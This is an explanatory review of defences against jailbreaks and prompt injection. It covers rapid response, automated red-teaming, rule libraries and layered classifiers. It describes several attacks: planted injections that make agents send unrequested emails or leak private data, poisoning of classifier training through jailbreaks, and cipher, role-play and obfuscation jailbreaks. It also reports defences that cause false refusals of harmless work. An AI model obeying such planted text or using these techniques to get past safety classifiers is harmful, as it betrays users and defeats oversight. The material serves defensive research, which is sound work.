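The defender sees between one and 25 successful examples of each strategy and makes its repair. It then faces new attacks on harmful requests that were not among those examples. The group defended three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each with Llama Guard 2 in front of it. They compared five methods of repair, all of which used the proliferated examples:

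- Guard fine-tuning retrains the input classifier as described above.
- The regex method has a language model write text patterns, and the system blocks any prompt that matches one.
- The embedding method converts prompts into numbers that represent their meaning and trains a simple statistical classifier on those numbers.
- The few-shot method leaves the guard's parameters alone but shows it the five most similar known attacks alongside each new prompt.
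- The defence-prompt method adds a protective passage to the end of the user's prompt.

Guard fine-tuning worked best. With one example per strategy, it cut attack success by an average of 99.6% on the same strategies and 93.6% on the unseen variants. These reductions are relative to the original rate, so an attack that had worked half the time would work 0.2% of the time after a 99.6% cut and 3.2% of the time after a 93.6% cut. Text patterns also cut success more than fifteenfold on the same strategies, but they did much worse on the variants, as expected of a method that matches wording.

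Proliferation accounted for much of the effect. When the group retrained the guard on the observed examples alone, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across both kinds of test. With 1,000 variants per strategy, the success rate fell to about 1.3%. The group had repeated the original examples to make both training sets the same size, so the improvement came from the variety of the examples, not their number. Using a stronger model to write the variants helped less. Moving from the weakest model (8 billion parameters) to the strongest (405 billion) cut the remaining attack success by about 40%, with uneven improvement across the models in between.

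Guard fine-tuning also added the fewest false refusals of the five methods. This result is weaker than it looks, because the harmless training and test prompts both came from WildChat. As Peng and colleagues acknowledge, part of the apparent improvement probably comes from fitting the guard to WildChat. That collection had also been filtered for inappropriate content, so it probably contained few borderline questions, such as a chemistry student's question about toxic compounds.

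### What the benchmark leaves out

The benchmark's "unseen" attacks all closely resemble attacks that the defender has seen. A guard that has learned from requests in one code and then catches requests in another has generalised only a little. The benchmark does not test strategies unlike any already known. A supporter of rapid response can reply that the developer would observe those strategies too and repair the guard again. This reply is fair as long as wholly new strategies appear more slowly than developers can deal with them.

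The attackers in the benchmark also do not adapt to the repair. Peng and colleagues generated the test attacks in advance, so even PAIR, which normally refines its requests using the target's answers, got no feedback from the repaired guard. This probably makes the results too favourable, since the attackers in Jain and colleagues' experiment succeeded by learning from their earlier attempts. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who learn how the repair works might design attacks around it.

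The researchers' own preparations include a small example of such adaptation. Ordinary many-shot jailbreaks never got past Llama Guard 2, because the guard detected the harmful content in the prompt. To include the strategy, the researchers added text that exploited the guard's tendency to follow instructions. The attack then worked, and an attacker who understood the guard could have made the same change.

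The benchmark also gives the defender a correctly identified example of every attack strategy. A real developer would have to find those examples among millions of conversations before it could repair anything. The benchmark tests only one round of repair, so its results do not show whether later repairs would weaken earlier ones.

### Rapid response at Anthropic

Anthropic adopted the method in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It requires these for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The main barrier is a set of safety classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs in real time. Rapid response is for jailbreaks that get past them. Anthropic aims to strengthen the classifiers against a newly discovered jailbreak "within days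 to weeks", depending on its severity (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

Anthropic puts much effort into finding jailbreaks. According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), more powerful classifiers review conversations afterwards, when speed and cost matter less, and outside firms watch public forums and black markets. A bounty programme pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic calculates that the top reward works out at $520 an hour for a skilled tester who takes about 50 hours. Its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) also offers a form for anyone to report a universal jailbreak that obtains information about biological threats.

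Anthropic tested the method on about 16,000 prompts that human testers had written while attacking an earlier version of its classifiers. The company sorted the prompts chronologically, trained a classifier on proliferated versions of the first half, and tested it on the second half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

This test is more realistic than RapidResponseBench in one respect, because the later attackers were free to try whatever they liked. But they were still attacking the old classifier, so they had no reason to abandon a technique that the new one would have blocked, and many were probably still developing ideas from the first half. The result suggests that attackers' methods change slowly when nothing forces them to change. It doesn't show how quickly attackers would have found another method after the repair.

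The speed of a repair depends mostly on the organisation. Anthropic reports that creating a new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes one to two hours, but deploying it can add days. It expects many classifier adjustments to take one to ten days. If an attack reveals a fundamental weakness, the company may need new defence techniques or changes to the architecture, which it expects to take weeks to months. It also accepts that some attacks will get around this kind of repair entirely.

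The repair raised the rate of false refusals on the biology questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thinks that adding more harmless examples from advanced biology would probably correct this. If it did not, a series of such repairs could make the model steadily less useful to biologists.

### Automating more of the repair

Later work has tried to automate the steps that Peng and colleagues left to people or took for granted. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) addressed one of these steps, observing new attacks. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road operator whose customer-service assistant runs on a language model. In a preliminary test, the standard guard Llama Guard 8B blocked 72% of plain harmful requests but only 12% of the same requests in a common encoding.

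The system measures how far each incoming prompt lies from the prompts the guard trained on. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system treats the prompt as a possible new attack and uses it to update the guard. It detected 95.5% of the unfamiliar jailbreaks in the test, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. The guard reached its best performance against a new attack after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard, although the slowest case took 38. Repeated updates barely changed the guard's performance on familiar prompts.

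This kind of detection works for attacks that look strange. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is much less useful against harmful requests in ordinary language on a subject the guard was not trained on. The paper describes a system that has been the main way of updating a commercial guard at Sangfor Technologies, a security company in Shenzhen, since April 2026. The new threats it has dealt with include requests disguised in classical Chinese or mathematical symbols, and plainly worded requests for help with gambling, which the guard had never learned to block.

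Each new threat used to take Sangfor's staff 40 to 90 hours, and they could deal with only three or four a month. Ming and colleagues report that an update now takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. In two months, the system closed 14 of 15 new threat scenarios without engineers having to take over.

The system differs from the original method mainly in how it generates training data. For a new disguise, such as classical Chinese, a language model works out the rules for how the disguise changes a text. It then applies these rules to requests that the company has already labelled as harmful or harmless. Because the guard also trains on harmless requests in the new disguise, it cannot simply learn to treat the disguise itself as dangerous. For a new subject such as gambling, the harmless examples are about the same subject, for instance advice on how to stop. The system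 then gives more weight to the kinds of example that the current guard gets wrong.

These figures come from the company's own researchers, and "closed" means that the guard met the company's own standard for release. Staff must also confirm each threat and supply at least 30 examples, compared with the single example in RapidResponseBench, and the 16 to 24 hours apparently do not include the time to collect them. A popular jailbreak may soon produce 30 examples, but an attacker who keeps a technique private and uses it sparingly might never produce that many.

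### Poisoning the repair process

Rapid response takes text written by attackers, generates more text like it, and trains a safeguard on the result. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rapid Poison* that an attacker can exploit this process. They presented the paper first at an ICLR workshop and then at ICML 2026. One of the lead researchers was affiliated with Anthropic.

The weak point is the proliferation model, which writes variants of the observed jailbreak. It has to read the jailbreak to imitate it, so an attacker can hide a prompt injection inside a jailbreak that works. Once the developer collects that jailbreak, the injection makes the model write training examples of the attacker's choosing. These receive the label "unsafe" because they came from an attack. The attacker does not need to change any labels or touch the harmless half of the training data.

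Huang and colleagues tested this on a copy of the repair process. They used the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 as the classifier and Gemini models to write the variants. The training set contained 6,000 prompts, half of them harmless. Each observed jailbreak produced about three training examples, so 18 poisoned jailbreaks among 900 poisoned about 1% of the set.

One of the attacker's two possible aims is to cause false refusals. If the poisoned examples are harmless texts that share a feature, such as a format, a subject or a name, the classifier learns to treat that feature as a sign of an attack. A company could use this to block mentions of a rival's name. Widespread false refusals could also push the developer to relax the classifier's threshold, which would let more real attacks through.

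The other aim is to make the classifier miss attacks. This is harder because the attacker can only add examples labelled unsafe. Huang and colleagues found that the attacker can do it by supplying harmless texts from which a recognisable theme has been removed. The classifier then sees the theme only in safe examples, and similar texts without the theme in unsafe ones, so it comes to treat the theme as a sign of safety. A later harmful request that includes the theme is likely to get through.

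| Aim | Prompts affected | Share misclassified with 1% poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| False refusals | Multiple-choice questions | 100% |
| False refusals | Questions about professional law | 98% |
| False refusals | Requests that mention ChatGPT | 98% |
| Missed attacks | Harmful requests that mention a generative AI tool | 96% |
| Missed attacks | Harmful requests with references to Harry Potter | 87% |

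Without poisoning, the classifier wrongly blocked almost none of the multiple-choice or law questions and missed 6% of the harmful requests that referred to Harry Potter. The damage was often narrow enough to escape notice. When the attack targeted one of five academic subjects, the classifier blocked an average of 77.8% of questions on that subject but only 4.7% of questions on the others. The results for ordinary traffic are less clear, because the paper reports a false refusal rate of up to 88% with 1% poisoning in one place and 39% to 50% with 5% poisoning in another.

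Huang and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, a second language model inspected each jailbreak before proliferation. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. At that rate, an attacker would have to submit about 175 poisoned jailbreaks to get 18 through, which would be much easier to notice. For the type that was hardest to detect, about 75 would be enough. The other remedy was to clean the flagged jailbreaks so that the developer could still learn from them. This worked badly because it often removed everything or left traces of the injection behind.

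The other remedy was to have the injection-resistant model MetaSecAlign write the variants. In the test on law questions, this reduced false refusals from 98% to zero. However, the injections were fixed texts, and Nasr and colleagues had beaten the same defence with adaptive attacks. Adaptive attacks would be harder here, because the attacker cannot see what the developer's proliferation model writes and only encounters the finished classifier later. An attacker could still practise on a private copy, since Peng and colleagues published their code.

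The experiment tested a copy of Anthropic's repair process, and the original may include checks that the copy lacked. The most obvious addition would be a reviewer who compares each generated example with its label, since both kinds of poisoning place harmless texts among the examples labelled unsafe. The Sangfor system already uses a language model to confirm that every example labelled harmful is harmful, and it sends the failures back to be rewritten. Ming and colleagues designed this check to catch mistakes rather than sabotage, so nobody yet knows how well it would stop an attacker who also tried to deceive the checking model.

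Huang and colleagues argue that a rapid response system cannot combine fast adaptation, good performance on harmless requests and resistance to manipulated training data, but their experiments show only that one version lacks that resistance. Checking takes time, but the Sangfor system completes an update, including its check, in less than a day. Deploying a new classifier at Anthropic can already take longer than that.

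## The case for finding new attacks automatically before outsiders do

Rapid response starts only after an attack has worked on a live service. A developer can also search for attacks itself, train its defences on whatever it finds, and repeat, hoping to fix weaknesses before anyone else discovers them. People used to do most of this red-teaming by hand, which is slow. Language models can now do much of it, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind train their commercial models on attacks found this way.

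OpenAI argues in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that a developer has advantages over outside attackers, who see only what a product shows its users. The developer has full access to the model, knows how the defences work and can spend far more on computing. OpenAI hopes to use these advantages to find attacks earlier and fix them faster, so that attacks become harder and more expensive. It still describes prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Nolan reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that outside experts called the risks "a feature not a bug".

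### How the search works

Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, which has an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack this agent. Systems of this kind work in a loop:

1. The attacker model receives a goal, such as making the agent send an email that the user did not ask for, and writes a prompt injection.
2. A simulator runs the target (here, the Atlas agent) on the injection and returns a record of its reasoning and actions. The attacker model uses the record to revise the injection, and can do this several times before submitting a final version.
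3. A judge, which may be a program or another language model, decides whether the final attack achieved the goal. Success earns a reward, so training strengthens the methods that worked.
4. The developer retrains the target to ignore the successful injections and carry on with the user's task. The retrained model becomes the next target.

In one demonstration, the attacker model put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI reports that the attacker model also found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports. By 22 December 2025, the company had given all Atlas users a new agent trained against such attacks. It published no attack success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much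 the new agent improved.

Google DeepMind published much more detail about its own searches. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe four methods:

- In Actor-Critic, one model writes injections and another suggests improvements, guided by the probability that Gemini will do what the attacker wants.
- Beam Search adds random tokens to an injection and keeps those that raise this probability.
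- TAP explores several lines of attack and drops the weakest, using only Gemini's finished output. An injection either works or fails, which gives the search little to go on, so TAP measures how closely the output resembles the action the attacker wants.
- Linear Generation rewrites successful injections in many styles and settings, and can produce thousands of training examples.

The goal was to make Gemini send out private information from a conversation, such as a passport number. Each injection had to work across hundreds of conversations that the attacker had not seen. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash without defences, TAP succeeded nearly 100% of the time in almost every setting. A highly successful injection cost less than $10 to find.

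### Why the attacker should keep learning

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, argue against training on a fixed collection of attacks, such as the results of a single search, because a model quickly learns the patterns in the collection and remains vulnerable to attackers who adapt. Once the model resists everything in the collection, it also has little left to learn. An attacker that trains alongside the model must keep finding new weaknesses to earn rewards, and these provide harder training examples.

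GPT-Red is a larger successor to OpenAI's earlier attacker models. It trains through self-play, learning at the same time as several defending models. The defenders earn rewards for resisting attacks and for completing the user's task, so they gain little by refusing everything. GPT-Red earns no reward for an attack that changes parts of the system a real attacker could not reach. Training against different defenders also discourages it from relying on the quirks of one model.

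The best evidence that continued learning helps comes from a smaller system for detecting jailbreaks. In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Zhejiang University developed an attacker and a safety classifier together. The attacker draws on a library of jailbreak strategies, which grew from 50 to 200 as the system collected ideas from public sources, combined and altered existing strategies, and revised failed ones. The system added a new strategy only if it differed enough from the others and worked at least 80% of the time on a small test model. To attack, the system tries one strategy and adds up to two more if the first fails. It learns from the results which combinations work well.

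The classifier started as Qwen3Guard, an existing model with 8 billion parameters, and trained for 20 rounds. In each round, the attacker disguised both harmful and harmless prompts, making up to 20 attempts per prompt to get the classifier to misjudge it. Training then minimised

L(θ) = E[ℓ(G(x̃), y)] + λ × E[ℓ(G(x), y)]

where θ stands for the classifier's parameters, x is the original prompt, x̃ is its disguised version, y is the correct label, and G is the classifier's judgement. E denotes an average over the prompts, and ℓ penalises wrong answers. The first term teaches the classifier to see through disguises, and the second keeps it accurate on plain prompts. Qi and colleagues gave the two terms equal weight (λ = 1).

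Disguising the harmless prompts reduced false refusals. Without this step, the classifier allowed 59% of harmless prompts in a test designed to provoke such refusals, compared with 80% for the full system.

Qi and colleagues compared the full system with four simpler versions that used the same number of training examples. The table shows the share of harmful prompts each one caught, averaged across nine test sets.

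| Source of the training attacks | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Fixed set, produced in advance by the final attacker | 89.6% |
| New attacks each round, from a fixed library of 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| New attacks each round, from a fixed library of 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| Growing library, developed without feedback from the classifier | 91.7% |
| Growing library, developed with feedback from the classifier | 95.0% |

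The fixed set came from the attacker with all 200 strategies, so a shortage of strategies does not explain its lower score. About half of the 5.4-point improvement over the fixed set came from writing new attacks against the current classifier. Growing the library helped only when the classifier's responses guided that growth. The differences are small, though, and each version seems to have been trained only once, so some of them may be due to chance.

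The group also tested kinds of attack it had kept out of training. These succeeded 54% of the time against an early version of the classifier and 26% against the final one. When the library stayed at its original 50 strategies, the final rate was 49%. The classifier had therefore learned to recognise more than the attacks it was trained on. But the group wrote these test attacks in advance and did not adapt them to the classifier, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more than 26% of the time.

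### What the developers measured after retraining

Google DeepMind used its searches to train Gemini 2.5. The team first created varied conversations containing private information, then inserted injections that had worked. To obtain examples of safe behaviour, it added a warning against revealing private information and kept the answers in which the model ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. The training data included attacks that used an email tool but none that used a calendar tool, so the calendar results show whether resistance carried over to a new tool. The searches then attacked Gemini 2.5 afresh, with these success rates:

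| Tool | Search method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, which matches the average drop in percentage points. Most of that drop comes from Beam Search, whose random tokens are easier to recognise as strange. For the two methods that write readable text, the average drop is only 29 points, and TAP still nearly always succeeded with the calendar tool. The researchers suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability offset some of the benefit of training, because models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack.

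Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had run only a static test. When they replayed 1,799 prompts containing injections developed against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5.

Shi and colleagues also added the warning to the retrained model's input, after the untrusted material. This cut TAP's success with the calendar tool from 94.6% to 6.2%. They present this as evidence for combining defences, but the same warning had already cut TAP's success to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so in this case the warning reduced TAP's success far more than the training did. The warning is also a blunt defence, since users sometimes want an agent to share private information. Shi and colleagues conclude that training can make attacks harder but cannot make a model immune, because nobody can list every possible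 attack.

OpenAI reports much better results for GPT-5.6, which it trained on attacks from GPT-Red. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), published in July, reports that GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol only 0.05% of the time. These are attempts by the user to override the developer's instructions, as opposed to text that somebody else hides on a web page. On OpenAI's hardest direct prompt injection test, the model failed one-sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI also found no loss of general ability or increase in unnecessary refusals.

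The training also worked against a new type of attack that an early version of GPT-Red had discovered, in which planted text imitates a model's reasoning and the model treats the text as its own. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, but succeed less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The 0.05% figure is a success rate per attempt, so it understates what a persistent attacker could achieve. It also comes from the same attacker that supplied the training examples, although OpenAI used new scenarios for the test. Resistance to one attacker may not carry over to another. Qi and colleagues used DARWIN's attacker on four published models that other researchers had trained against evolving attackers, and it succeeded on 92% to 100% of harmful requests, using up to 60 queries for each. Those models were small, and OpenAI used far more computing power and a much wider range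 of scenarios, so GPT-5.6 may well hold up better. An independent team would need to test this with its own adaptive attacker. Wallace and colleagues themselves write that robustness "remains far from solved".

### Learning rules instead of retraining

Retraining a large model after each discovery is expensive. Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, propose a cheaper method that leaves the model's parameters alone and gives it a growing library of written rules. The system, developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, works as follows:

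1. When a request arrives, the system finds up to three relevant rules, along with the more general rules that cover them, and adds them to the agent's instructions.
2. The agent carries out the task.
3. A judge reads the full record of what the agent did. If the agent caused harm, the judge identifies what went wrong.
4. A language model turns this failure into one or more rules, each stating when it applies, which warning signs to look for and how to respond.
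5. The system merges a new rule with a similar one, places it under a more general rule, or starts a new group.

On AgentDojo, the attack success rate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 49.0% to 0.42%. The share of user tasks that the agent completed during attacks rose from 44% to 88%. Le and colleagues also tested the system with two adaptive jailbreak methods on HarmBench:

| Agent | AutoDAN-Turbo, undefended | AutoDAN-Turbo, with rules | X-Teaming, undefended | X-Teaming, with rules |
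|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.0% | 17.8% | 50.0% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 30.3% | 7.1% | 15.6% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 19.4% | 10.4% | 28.1% | 10.5% |

Turning failures into general rules worked better than showing the agent past attacks. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the AutoDAN-Turbo attack succeeded 42% of the time when the agent saw only records of earlier attacks. Rules reduced this to 28%, and organising them into groups reduced it to 18%.

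Much of the benefit came from the earliest rules. In one test with GLM-5.2, X-Teaming succeeded on 23.4% of harmful requests against the undefended agent. The rate fell to 13.4% when the researchers stopped adding rules after the first 100 requests, and to 9.4% when the system kept learning.

The rules also caused some false refusals. On harmless tasks from the agent benchmark AgentHarm, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score fell from 67.3% to 63.1%. Some of these tasks involved steps that looked suspicious but had a legitimate purpose, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge classified these tasks as harmful, and the resulting rules blocked similar harmless tasks.

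In these tests, the system started without any rules and learned only after an attack had succeeded, so on its own it is closer to rapid response than to finding attacks in advance. Le and colleagues designed it so that a developer could close this gap by filling the library beforehand with rules from automated red-teaming. They acknowledge that the system may still not find a relevant rule for attacks unlike any in the library. The system also learns nothing from harm that the judge misses. In the experiments, the judge was the same model as the agent, so an attack that deceived the agent might sometimes deceive the judge too.

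### What an automated attacker can miss

OpenAI has advantages over outsiders. It trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs, and the Atlas attacker could read reasoning that OpenAI hides from users. But an outsider needs only one successful attack, while the developer has to find and repair as many as possible. Google DeepMind's $10 injections show that a single success could be cheap, at least against an undefended model.

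The search also covers only what the attacker model can invent. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, human competitors together did better than the automated search. But in OpenAI's copy of another prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human red-teamers did so in 13%. Part of this lead probably came from repeated attempts with feedback, because an ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human result with a single attack per scenario and did better when it could query the target. These percentages do not show how many of the human attacks the software missed, which matters more to a developer deciding whether to keep using human testers, as OpenAI does.

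DARWIN's results suggest that automated attackers still benefit greatly from human ideas. When Qi and colleagues stopped their attacker from collecting strategies from public sources, its success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.2% to 52.0%. Removing any other part of the system had a smaller effect. Much of the attacker's strength therefore came from strategies outsiders had already published, so a developer using it would not have found those strategies first.

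The scenarios developers choose also limit the search. In each scenario, GPT-Red could alter either one tool's response or a small set of files. The encrypted web page that deceived Grok would fit within this limit if the simulated agent could run code, but an attack split between an email and a web page would not. Developers can add scenarios that allow such attacks once they think of them.

Some deceptions may be hard to train against even when the developer knows about them. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a shift in real attacks from bare commands to social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people. One example looked like a routine message about a company restructuring and worked 50% of the time in testing. Recognising such a message can be as hard as recognising a lie, often without the context needed to check it. OpenAI therefore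 also limits what its agents can do if an attack deceives them.

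## The case for layered filters that make attacks slow and costly

Supporters of layered filters, like developers who train their models on attacks found in advance, expect some attacks to succeed, and they judge a defence mainly by how much work it takes to beat. Each filter may have gaps, but several together might make a ten-minute attack take several days. Many attackers would then give up, and the rest would make many blocked attempts that the developer could notice.

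The argument is strongest for harms that require a lot of help. Making a chemical or biological weapon takes many steps, and somebody without scientific training would need reliable, detailed answers about nearly all of them. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, published by Anthropic in January 2025, Sharma, Tong and colleagues conclude that a developer should therefore worry most about universal jailbreaks. The paper describes the best-known system of layered filters and compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, which all have holes but let something through the stack only where the holes line up.

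### When extra layers help

Suppose a service runs three filters in a row, and each misses 10% of attacks. If the filters fail independently, 0.1% of attacks get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). An attacker trying unrelated attacks would need about 1,000 attempts for each success, compared with ten against a single filter. But if the same attacks defeat all three filters, 10% still get through, and the extra filters only add running costs and false refusals.

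Even a small shared weakness removes most of the benefit. Suppose 1% of attacks use a disguise that no filter can read, and the filters otherwise fail independently. About 1.07% of attacks then get through, more than ten times as many as with full independence. An attacker who finds one of these disguises can keep using it, so the average across all attacks matters less than how hard the shared weakness is to find. Designers therefore try to build layers that examine different material or work in different ways.

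### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic's system puts safety classifiers around a model that already has refusal training. Sharma and colleagues build them in four steps:

1. The developer writes a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that describes permitted and forbidden content. For example, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals.
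2. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals from the results.
3. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also reads descriptions of jailbreak techniques and invents new attacks, some of which extend over several messages.
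4. The developer trains an input classifier and an output classifier on this material, together with ordinary harmless text that helps to limit false refusals.

After each token the model produces, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Because this check runs while the model is writing, the user can start reading immediately.

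Each of the two classifiers can catch some attacks that the other misses. A prompt full of nonsense characters may get past the input classifier, but the output classifier can still recognise a harmful answer. An attacker might then ask the model to encode its answer, so Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up such an encoding. To cover a new kind of threat, the developer can change the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

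### The first tests

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They had two months to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Anthropic estimates that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the attacks, and nobody got answers to all ten questions with a single jailbreak.

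Willison objected that jailbreaks that work on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. The attackers found such jailbreaks. Nine of the 113 reports contained answers to more than six questions at the half-detail standard. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unprotected model would give, no report contained answers to more than five, and the most successful attacker got answers to six across all of their reports.

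Sharma and colleagues use that last result in a rough model of a process with many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting all ten answers in a ten-step process is 0.6% (0.6¹⁰). This assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult, but in the test four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest. An attacker might also find some of the missing steps elsewhere. The calculation supports a focus on universal jailbreaks for long projects, but Willison's objection still applies to harms that need only one or two answers.

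Each classifier added protection. On a sample of the attackers' prompts, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with only refusal training, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The output classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier. Sharma and colleagues give no result for the output classifier alone on these prompts, so it is unclear how independently the two classifiers failed.

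A different kind of gap was in the software that connected the filters to the model. An error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged a response, and this helped an attacker who had reported what seemed to be a universal jailbreak.

The prototype was also unusable as a product, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The researchers then built a version that covered only chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers, more examples of harmless content and recalibrated thresholds. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the work, reports that in a test on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

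These figures come from a different system than the one that withstood 3,000 hours of attacks. The 4.4% comes from a static test, and the researchers had used a set of jailbreak prompts to choose the classifiers' thresholds, which may have made the result look somewhat better. The increase in refusals was too small to be statistically significant in the sample of 5,000 conversations. The improved method refused more ordinary traffic, about 1.74%, when the researchers applied it to all four kinds of weapon.

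In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to make it answer eight such questions. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them had a universal jailbreak, and another had one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The most successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words.

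Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in a real service it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and fixed the weakness. Both points are reasonable, but the second means that the filters depend on a working rapid response system.

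### Constitutional Classifiers++

Later attacks exploited the way the original system judged prompts and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden request through harmless material and has the model put them together. In an output obfuscation attack, the model answers in metaphors or code words, so the answer looks harmless to a classifier that is not given the prompt.

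These disguises also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. A weapon-maker who gets past the filters may therefore receive poor advice. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that somebody could find a disguise that harms the answers less.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to catch these attacks by replacing the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It did better in tests but used 50% more compute than the older pair.

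They reduced the compute required by using a cascade. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which determines whether to block them. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because an alarm only leads to another check. It uses about a third as much compute as the larger one and passes on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore uses about 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the larger classifier on everything, and the small classifier accounts for about 77% of that.

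The final design replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that calculates a score from the numbers the main model has already produced while processing the text. This adds almost nothing to the cost. For one open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The system then combines two scores:

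z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

If the combined score z is too high, the system blocks the exchange.

Training the probe was difficult because it has to give a score after every token, while each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph, but one of them later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead minimised

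L = Σ wₜ × ℓ(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ is proportional to exp(z̄ₜ/τ)

Here y is the label, z̄ₜ is the probe's average score over the 16 tokens up to position t, σ turns that score into a probability, ℓ penalises wrong predictions, and τ controls how unequal the weights are. Positions where the probe's score is low get very little weight, so a low score on the opening paragraph adds little penalty. A confident false alarm gets a large weight. Averaging over 16 tokens prevents one odd word from triggering a block.

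The probe also made the layers more independent. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the small classifier's did, although all three had trained on similar data. Combining the probe with the larger classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. This was a static test, so it does not show how independent the layers remain when an attacker tries to defeat both. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did, which could affect researchers.

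Cunningham and colleagues had people attack each version. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Cost relative to the first generation | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
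| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. How much refusals improved depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the version of the older system in this study refused only 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The cascade without a probe refused even less.

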